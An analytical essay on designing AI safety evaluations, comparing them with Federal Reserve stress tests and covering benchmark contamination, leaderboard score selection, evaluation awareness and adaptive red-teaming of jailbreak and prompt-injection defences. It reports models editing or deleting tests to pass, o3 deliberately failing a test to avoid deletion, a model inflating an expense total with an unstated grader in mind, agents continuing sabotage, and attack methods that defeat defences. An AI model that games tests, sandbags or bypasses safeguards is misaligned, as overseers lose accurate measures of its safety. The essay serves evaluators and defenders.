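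For years the Fed disclosed some of its bank stress test and kept the rest secret. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it published the hypothetical recession by 15 February but applied most of it to banks' balance sheets as of the previous 31 December, so banks learned the details too late to rearrange their loans for that year's test. The Fed revealed less about its models. From 2019 it gave some information about their structure and listed the key variables, but it did not publish them in full.

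Economic theory gives some support to more disclosure. In the earliest version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2017) challenged the conventional wisdom that regulators should keep their models secret to prevent gaming. They showed that secrecy may also deter investments that would benefit society, because a bank that cannot tell how harshly the test will treat a useful loan may not make it. In the published version, Leitner and Williams (2023) found that a regulator can solve this problem by making the test easier, but that some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

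The equivalent problem in AI would be a chatbot that refuses too much. If a developer fears failing a secret test for biological misuse, it could make its model refuse requests from students and doctors as well as would-be attackers. An evaluator could reduce this risk by publishing examples of requests it considers harmless, without revealing the harmful ones it will test. Leitner and Williams' result doesn't show how much evaluators should disclose about AI tests, but it is a good reason not to assume that total secrecy has no downside.

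The Fed has since disclosed much more about its test, partly under legal pressure. Bank trade groups sued it, arguing that a test that sets binding capital requirements should go through public notice and comment, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. In 2025 the Fed published its models' equations, variables and coefficients, and proposed to invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. The board approved the final rules six to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

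Christopher Waller, a Fed governor who supported the proposals, expected them to improve accountability, build confidence in the test's fairness and bring useful feedback (Waller, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*). There is some evidence for his argument, since two provisions of the final framework came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026). This shows that the Fed used some of the feedback, but not that the test became more accurate.

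Michael Barr, another governor, voted against it. Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and temporarily adjust their balance sheets to look safer. He also expected public comments to work as a "one-way ratchet", since banks would object where a model was too harsh but not where it was too lenient. AI developers would have the same incentive if evaluators asked them to comment on a draft test.

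The Fed acknowledged much of this in its proposal. It warned that disclosure could make it easier for banks to minimise their capital requirements, and that banks might come to rely on the Fed's models instead of their own, which it called "model monoculture". It still judged that the benefits justified the drawbacks. Barr replied that the Fed had not tried to estimate how much gaming would lower capital. This is a serious gap, because the decision depended on weighing the benefits against the drawbacks.

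Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. This figure measures the effect of more lenient models, not gaming. The Fed said changes to its revenue models would largely offset the increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

The worry that public comment would make the test slow to change has a historical precedent. Barr's *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025) describes the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies, before the financial crisis. Their regulator took more than five years to get its models through public comment and then never updated them, and the test failed to capture the growing risks. A milder version appeared in February 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027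 so that it could first take public feedback on its models into account. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels.

AI models change much faster than mortgages, so a test that took five years to approve would be useless.

The Fed kept some protection against gaming. Its proposal moved the balance-sheet date back to 30 September so that it could publish the scenarios for comment after that date, when it would be too late for banks to adjust to them. The drawback is that the test uses figures a quarter older. Under the final rules, banks with large trading operations will also face two hypothetical market shocks a year instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever causes the bigger loss, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. This should make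 it harder for a bank to do well by positioning itself for a single shock.

The Fed expects no material change in total capital requirements, while Barr expects the test to become much weaker. Nobody yet knows who is right, because the new rules set the models for the 2027 test and gaming may take several years to show up.

### A public threat model with secret items

For safeguard evaluations, these cases favour a mixed design. The evaluator publishes the threat model, the standard for passing and a general description of the method, but keeps the exact items secret. It would have to take these steps in the right order:

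1. The evaluator publishes the threat model and the types of attack it may use.
2. The developer prepares, then fixes the version of the model and safeguards that it will submit.
3. The evaluator draws items at random from a larger pool and runs the test.
4. The developer sees the items that its model failed, and the evaluator retires them.

Fixing the model version before the test, like the Fed's balance-sheet date, stops the developer from making last-minute changes for that test. The developer can still apply what it learned to its next model, so the evaluator has to retire the test items. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator also needs a no-record agreement like the one OpenAI offers, or the items may be secret only until their first use.

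Lazear's formula gives a rough idea of how much to announce. In the example with a preparation cost of 10 per item, the developer prepared for nothing when the test was drawn secretly from all 100 items, and for ten items when the evaluator announced exactly which ten it would test. Suppose the evaluator instead announces a pool of 49 items and secretly draws ten. Each item in the pool then has a 10 in 49 chance of appearing, so the expected loss from leaving it unprepared is about 10.2, slightly more than the cost of preparing for it. The developer therefore prepares for all 49, although the evaluator tests only ten.

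The developer can still safely ignore the other 51 items. To address this, the evaluator could choose a different pool at random for each round of testing. Similarly, in policing, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional random periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. For AI safeguards, a changing pool would work best if the developer kept its old protections in place while adding new ones.

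When an evaluator is unsure how much to disclose, it should start by disclosing less, since it can release its items later. Barr pointed out that the Fed could not take back the details of its models if the public comments showed that publishing them had been a mistake.

Other researchers cannot repeat a test whose items are secret, so they may be unable to tell whether a surprising result came from the model or from a badly written question. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argued that bank regulators' confidential models prevented independent checks of their accuracy, and that inaccurate models could lead to costly misallocation of banks' resources. An AI evaluator could let a second group inspect the items in confidence, and could publish the items after retiring them. However, each extra person who sees the items could leak them, and replacing retired items is expensive,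 especially in hacking tests that rely on unpublished software flaws.

The developer also needs a way to contest the result, because the scoring guide may contain a wrong answer, or a response marked as dangerous may contain only what is already in textbooks. Seeing the items its model failed would let the developer argue its case, ideally to someone who works for neither side, and would help it fix real weaknesses. It still wouldn't see the items its model passed, so it couldn't point out that some were too easy, though it would have little reason to do so anyway. A government evaluator whose items contain secret intelligence may not be able to show the developer even the failed items.

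Developers have a stronger case for contesting a test when failing it has more serious consequences. Banks went to court because the Fed's test set binding requirements. Barr suggested that the Fed instead stop using the test to set those requirements, raise ordinary capital requirements to compensate, and stay free to change its models quickly. For the same reason, AI evaluators can keep more of their tests secret when their findings are only advisory. If governments start using those tests to decide whether a company may release a model, developers will have a much stronger claim to see the items and challenge them before the decision takes effect.

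## How do developers prepare, and when does preparation distort the result?

A developer can prepare for a safety test by fixing a model's weaknesses or by teaching it to pass that particular test, and the score may be the same either way. Evaluators can tell which happened by checking whether the improvement holds on material the developer has not seen.

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 40 of the 100 prompts on a list that its developer knows. The developer retrains it, and it now gives harmful answers to only 2. Testers then write 100 new prompts of the same kind and check that the old version gives harmful answers to about 40 of these too. If the retrained chatbot gives 2 or 3 harmful answers to the new prompts, it is safer. If it gives 38, it has mostly learned the list. If it gives 21, harmful answers fell by 38 on the known prompts but by only 19 on the new ones, so half of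 the gain carried over.

The result also depends on how much the new prompts differ from the old ones. The chatbot may handle reworded versions of the old prompts but fail when someone asks in another language or spreads the request over ten messages. The threat model should determine how much the testers vary the prompts.

Some preparation does carry over to unfamiliar tests. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of such attacks in 129 browser environments that, according to the company, the model never saw in training. With the extra safeguards switched off, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. The model memorising the environments cannot explain this improvement. However, Anthropic built the environments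 itself, so they may resemble its training material more than an outsider's would.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination is easiest to see in programming tests, because a model can reproduce a known answer exactly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from bug reports in public software projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from a larger set.

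In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem over 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and exact fix when given only its identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

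OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. The figure does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose these 138 for their difficulty.

Contamination raises scores more when the tests are faulty. If a test requires an arbitrary function name that even a good programmer could not guess, a model can still pass by remembering the name from the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its chain of thought a setting that the hidden tests required, along with the software version that had introduced it. This part of the score does not carry over to new bugs, because that knowledge would not help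 fix them.

The audit shows that contamination exists but does not measure how much it raised scores. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody knows how much of that increase came from skill. OpenAI's questioning also included invitations to play a "memory game", so it shows what a model can recall when pushed to remember, which may be more than the model uses when solving a problem normally.

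Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct answers make it look less capable. A developer using the benchmark to judge how close a model is to a dangerous threshold cannot assume that these errors cancel out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew this advice and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Models may have passed these from memory, but some had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass.

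### Many private attempts, one published score

A developer can also raise its score by taking a test many times and publishing the best result. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model. These scores measure popularity rather than safety, but the same statistics apply to any test that a developer can repeat in private.

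In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

Each score reflects both a model's true quality and luck in the votes, so the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose luck typically moves a score by about 10 points in either direction, which is consistent with the paper's margins of error of roughly 20 points. If a company entered 27 identical copies of a model, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the model's true level.

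Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four competing models scored between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and let every company test several versions. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that a simulation in the paper, which showed much larger gains, depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. That objection is fair, and the paper also describes the simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10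 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

LMArena's objection to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. It correctly pointed out that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from noise, because it can publish the higher score.

Votes cast after release provide a good check because they are new to the developer. LMArena promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score and to limit each company to a few versions at a time, for example three. Publishing every score would also address the blogger Simon Willison's complaint that hiding weaker results deprives the public of useful information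 about how well companies are doing.

The problem also arises outside leaderboards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after launching the model in September 2026. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

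Readers could not tell whether the changes were corrections or second attempts. Some of the changes improved the scores of Anthropic's models, so they do not prove that OpenAI picked favourable runs. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not state how many questions the hallucination test contained. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI data and evaluation, proposed that developers explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. For a safety test, they should also fix the settings beforehand and state how many times they ran it.

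### When the developer owns the test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created with OpenAI's funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the original 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep.

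Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal it, and received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch later accepted that it should have been more open. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

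OpenAI's ownership of the problems does not show that it cheated, and a developer has good reasons to want an uncontaminated test of its own models. But even without training on the problems, a developer could use them to choose between versions of a model or to decide which areas of mathematics to work on. A promise not to train on them would not necessarily prevent these uses.

The problems that Epoch withheld provide some evidence. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared the results for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model:

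| Problems | What OpenAI could see | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3: 237 problems | Problems and solutions | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3: 53 problems | Problems only | 42% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest): 28 problems | Problems and solutions | 25% |
| Tier 4: 20 problems | Neither | 55% |

In the easier tiers, the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. In Tier 4, it did much better on problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had memorised the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

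These results are reassuring, but the comparison was too small to detect a moderate advantage. With 53 problems in one group and 237 in the other, a standard statistical test could distinguish a difference from chance only if it were at least about 15 percentage points. The withheld Tier 4 problems may also be easier, which could hide an advantage on the problems that OpenAI owns. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them came from the withheld 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

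### Practising on similar tasks

A developer can keep every test item out of its training data and still train on tasks that closely resemble the test. Reinforcement learning often uses simulated environments with automatic graders. If such an environment has the same tools, format and scoring as a safety test, the model may learn useful skills along with habits that only help it score well with that kind of grader.

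Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the Arena's style, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that the model would gain as much in the real Arena. Still, it shows that training on a test's style can produce a large gain that mostly doesn't carry over to other tasks.

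The same could happen in a safeguard evaluation. If developers train a chatbot against a grader that looks for an opening refusal, it may learn to refuse first and then give the harmful answer. The chatbot would then do well on new prompts as long as the same grader marked them. Testers who want to know whether the gain generalizes therefore need to change the scoring method as well as the prompts.

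Anthropic used AI models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training. It found cases in which the model tried to satisfy grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task as instructed, or edited or deleted tests in order to pass. The summaries do not give a rate, so they cannot show how much this behaviour affected any published score.

### When the model recognises the test

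Evaluation awareness makes it harder to tell whether a model's good behaviour in tests carries over to real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. They can also ask it to tell test transcripts from real ones, or look for signs of awareness in its internal activity. These methods can give very different results. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

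UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 in 2026, and Anthropic reproduced the findings in the model's system card. The institute had the model work as an AI research agent and checked whether it would sabotage safety research. In one version, the transcript began with the agent already sabotaging the research, to see whether the model would continue. The institute also gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one artificial copy, and asked which was real, a question that random guessing would get right 50% of the time.

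| Model | Picked the real transcript | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 0.1% |

Opus 5 behaved best and was also the best at recognising real transcripts. It may be a safer model, or it may have noticed that it was being tested. The Mythos 5 result is some evidence against the second explanation, because that model was also good at telling the transcripts apart but continued the sabotage far more often than the others. A model that can recognise a test therefore does not necessarily behave well in it.

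If a model recognises tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour could be much lower than its rate when it doesn't recognise them. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples. If a hypothetical model with the same result recognised 95% of tests and always behaved well in those, both lapses would have come from the roughly 74 samples it failed to recognise. That is a rate of 2.7%, or 20 times the measured one. This is not an estimate for Opus 5, because picking the real transcript from a pair on request is different from noticing a test unprompted. UK AISI concluded that it could not be confident that Opus 5's good performance represented its behaviour in real use.

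Opus 5 rarely mentioned the possibility of a test unprompted. It did so in 9.8% of samples in the main evaluation, and in 2.8% when it had to continue the sabotage. The institute attributed the low rates mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic. Anthropic also found fewer such remarks than from earlier models in its own tests, but did not know why. More realistic scenarios may make a model less likely to suspect a test, but the model could also suspect one without mentioning it.

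Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, the model planned to include both and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task had mentioned a grader. The model's final answer gave the inflated total without a note.

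This is good evidence that a model can take a grader into account without saying so, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Anthropic mostly examined an early version of Opus 5, using transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The tool's descriptions may also be wrong.

Training could plausibly increase this kind of awareness. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for satisfying graders, so a model that learns to recognise graded tasks and guess the grading criteria may earn more reward. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model used a forbidden tool during internal use of the company's software, and the descriptions again referred to a grader, although Anthropic noted that this was not a training environment. The habit may have spread from training to ordinary work, but the example does not prove it.

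Safety training may have a similar effect if its scenarios resemble safety tests. A model that sees many staged opportunities for blackmail or sabotage could learn to be on its best behaviour in such situations. A developer who trains a model not to mention tests could also make the problem harder to detect, because the model might still recognise tests without saying so.

There is evidence that models sometimes act on what they believe about a test. O'Brien describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The researchers had planted the note, so the experiment shows that a model may change its behaviour when it knows a test's consequences, but not that it would have recognised the test by itself.

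One response is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Anthropic monitored Opus 5's work inside the company and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Real use is less artificial than a staged scenario, but monitoring may miss well-hidden misbehaviour, and ordinary work offers few opportunities for serious sabotage. The results also come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model at all.

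### What the remedies can detect

Held-out items can expose a model that has memorised the known ones, if there are enough held-out items and they are as difficult as the known ones. They are less useful against shortcuts that a model finds during the test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

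Even when the questions are hidden, a model's score can depend on the choice of software used to run it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a semi-private set of puzzles with the standard software, and 99.9% on the same set with software that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. Either score may be fair, depending on which set-up people will use, so an evaluator needs to report the software along with the result.

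Mistakes in hidden questions can also go uncorrected for a long time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems in June 2026, well over a year after announcing the benchmark.

Using new questions for each test gives stronger protection against memorisation, because a model cannot have trained on questions that did not yet exist. Anthropic tested Opus 5, whose knowledge ends in May 2026, on the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a developer can still prepare for a familiar style of question. Chatbot Arena constantly receives new questions from users, yet *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it hard to compare models tested at different times.

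Marker strings, often called canary strings, help developers keep tests out of their training data. The test's creator puts a unique sequence of characters in every file, and developers remove any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the sequence from memory, it has probably trained on some of those files. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the marker or discusses the answers elsewhere, so a model that can't complete the sequence may still have trained on the answers. Markers would have done little for SWE-bench Verified, because its solutions were in public software projects before the benchmark existed.

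Comparing older and later test items can reveal contamination. If a model solves 80% of the problems published before its training data ends but only 50% of later ones, it may have memorised some of the older problems, or the later ones may be harder for it. To tell which, testers can give both sets to other models that have seen neither. If those models also drop by 30 points, the later problems are harder, but if they drop by only 5, the first model had an unusual advantage on the older ones. For FrontierMath, this would mean checking whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems OpenAI owns than on the rest, by a wider margin than its competitors' models do. The method cannot detect preparation that helps equally with both sets, such as practice on the test's format.

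Developers' written statements cover some of what these comparisons miss, because only the developer knows everything that went into training. Anthropic states that, except where noted, none of the evaluations in its alignment assessment of Opus 5 use the same tools, prompts or "fine-grained scenario designs" as the model's training. This is more informative than a promise not to train on the test, but it still allows training scenarios that are broadly similar to those in the evaluations.

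Outsiders usually cannot verify a developer's statement about how it prepared for a test, and the statement alone does not show whether preparation distorted the result. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of its assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentations in the claims it checked but did find omissions, and Anthropic revised the text. Such a review may catch honest mistakes, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and the records it could read. A list of the training environments that most resemble its test would be more useful to an outside evaluator, which could then design new tasks that differ from them.

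## What changes when red-teamers can adapt to the defence?

New test questions can show that a model has memorised the old ones, but they don't change in response to the model's answers, as an attacker's requests do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a forged invoice and gets a refusal will reword the request, try again and keep whatever works. A safeguard's test results therefore depend heavily on whether testers may change their attacks after seeing how it responds.

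A safeguard that stops nearly every attack in a static test can fail against almost all adaptive attacks, which red-teamers design or adjust in response to the particular defence. In a static test, red-teamers cannot do this because the attacks were chosen before the developer built the defence or before the testers saw it.

### Five ways to red-team a safeguard

| Method | What the attackers know | Number of tries | Feedback | Who moves last |
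|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Nothing about this defence | Usually one pass through the list | None | The developer, who can prepare for published attacks |
| Automated search | Anything from the model's outputs to its internals | Hundreds or thousands per target | A score after each try | The attacking program, within its repertoire |
| Expert team | Often the design of the defence | As many as fit into days or weeks | The experts' own reading of the answers | The experts, until their access ends |
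| Open contest | The rules, and sometimes nothing about the defence | Up to hundreds of thousands, across all participants | Usually an automatic verdict | The participants, if the organisers freeze the defence |
| Paid bounty | The target and the conditions for payment | As many as participants care to make | A verdict on each report | The participants, until the developer repairs what they found |

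A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat it. Automated search takes more, but it can run overnight against many targets, as long as a program can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Experts can judge whether an answer about chemistry would really help someone, though a small team may share blind spots. Contests and bounties bring in people with very different ideas, but bounty participants have little reason to do more than the payment requires.

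Organisers also have to decide how much feedback an attacker would realistically get. An attacker who tricks an AI agent into emailing them a file knows the trick worked when the file arrives, but one who extracts a recipe for a poison may not find out whether it is correct until they try to follow it.

### Why old attacks flatter a new defence

Researchers often test a new safeguard on attacks that others have published and that worked against an earlier model. The safeguard can block these attacks by picking up on features they happen to share, without detecting harmful intent, so blocking them may be less impressive than it looks.

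Perplexity filters, for example, flag text that a language model predicts poorly. They catch most automated attacks that add near-gibberish to a request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tried such a filter on jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent prose. It detected none of them in 3,000 test records.

Cryptographers have long had a rule against relying on an attacker's ignorance. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to be secret. An army can change a stolen key much faster than it can replace a cipher that all its units use.

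For AI, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a safeguard should work even against people who know its design. Attackers may learn the design from a research paper, from a former employee or by probing the product. If the safeguard works only while its design is secret, one leak could disable it everywhere at once. The principle still allows evaluators to keep test items secret, because a test item is more like a key, which they can replace.

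### Twelve defences, attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The team used four kinds of attack:

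- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to a prompt would help most.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that come closer to success.
- Search keeps a pool of attempts and has a language model write variations on them.
- Human red-teamers use their own ingenuity.

In all four methods, the attacker proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the promising attempts to write the next ones. For each defence, the team chose the methods it thought most likely to work.

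| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds wording that tells the model what to obey | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more against each |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% against MetaSecAlign, 100% against the others |
| Uses a separate model to screen text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% against PIGuard, about 90% or more against the others |
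| Relies on a check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% against Data Sentinel, 95% against MELON |

These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences, but they show how little the original tests measured. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents.

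With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's standard attack every time, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer could have put a useless filter in front of the model, run only the standard attack and reported an attack success rate of 0%.

Tests of the MELON defence give a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden instruction in place of the user's request, and treats matching actions as a warning sign. Search-based attacks succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of this check and 76% of the time without it. Keeping the method secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the defence still failed in most cases.

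Some defences gave partial protection. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate of search attacks from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that more attempts would overcome these defences too, but they did not demonstrate it. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed from 72% to 54%.

For the human attacks, the team ran a contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and they received an automatic verdict on each attempt.

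At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where the team could compare people with search, while search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries per scenario. This partly compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and search did better than the other two. The paper's main figures also count a hijack as a success even when the agent fails to finish the user's own task, which a real user might notice.

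These attacks may require more skill and computing power than most criminals have. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. They consider a defence insecure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips, but they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Whether that protection is enough depends on the threat model.

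### A government test with new attacks

Government testers found the same gap in a commercial model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one.

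The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about an agent's environment.

An open contest extended the finding to newer models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others.

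Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An evaluator with little time could therefore concentrate on the most robust model and reuse the successful attacks on the rest. This would be only a static test of the other models, so it could reveal weaknesses but not rule them out.

### When a static test is enough

Pratap and colleagues ran 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, without adapting them, against six defences on six downloadable models. They reasoned that if a defence fails against off-the-shelf attacks, claiming that it resists adaptive ones is no excuse. This is a good argument, but it applies only to defences that fail. One monitor that watches whole conversations raised no alert during 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks, which is enough to reject it in that set-up. If it had caught them all, an adaptive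 test would still have been necessary.

Fixed attacks are also useful for testing changes to the defence. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. Some of these detectors compare each prompt with a set of reference examples, and the researchers changed these examples but kept the attacks the same. Better coverage of one family of attacks could mean worse coverage of another, and a detector with a high average score could still miss most attacks from one family. That weakness matters more in an adaptive test, because an attacker who discovers it can use that family every time.

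An adaptive test can still be weak. JBShield, another detector that reads internal signals, was reported to hold a standard automated attack to a 0% success rate, even after JBShield's creators modified the attack to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) redesigned the attack several times, learning from each version's failures. The final version got past the detector in 46.2% of cases on average.

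Derya and Sunar then built a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is encouraging, but JBShield's creators had also failed to break their own defence, and outsiders would have more reason to keep trying.

### The Constitutional Classifiers contests

Anthropic held two contests in which participants knew in advance what would count as success. They were trying to get past Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard made of two filters. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the model's answer as it is being written and can cut the answer off. Anthropic trains the filters on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

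The first contest, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), was a paid bounty. Of the 405 people invited, 183 took an active part. Participants received a description of the system's design and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets round the safeguards across a whole subject. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an average answer from a helpful-only model. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

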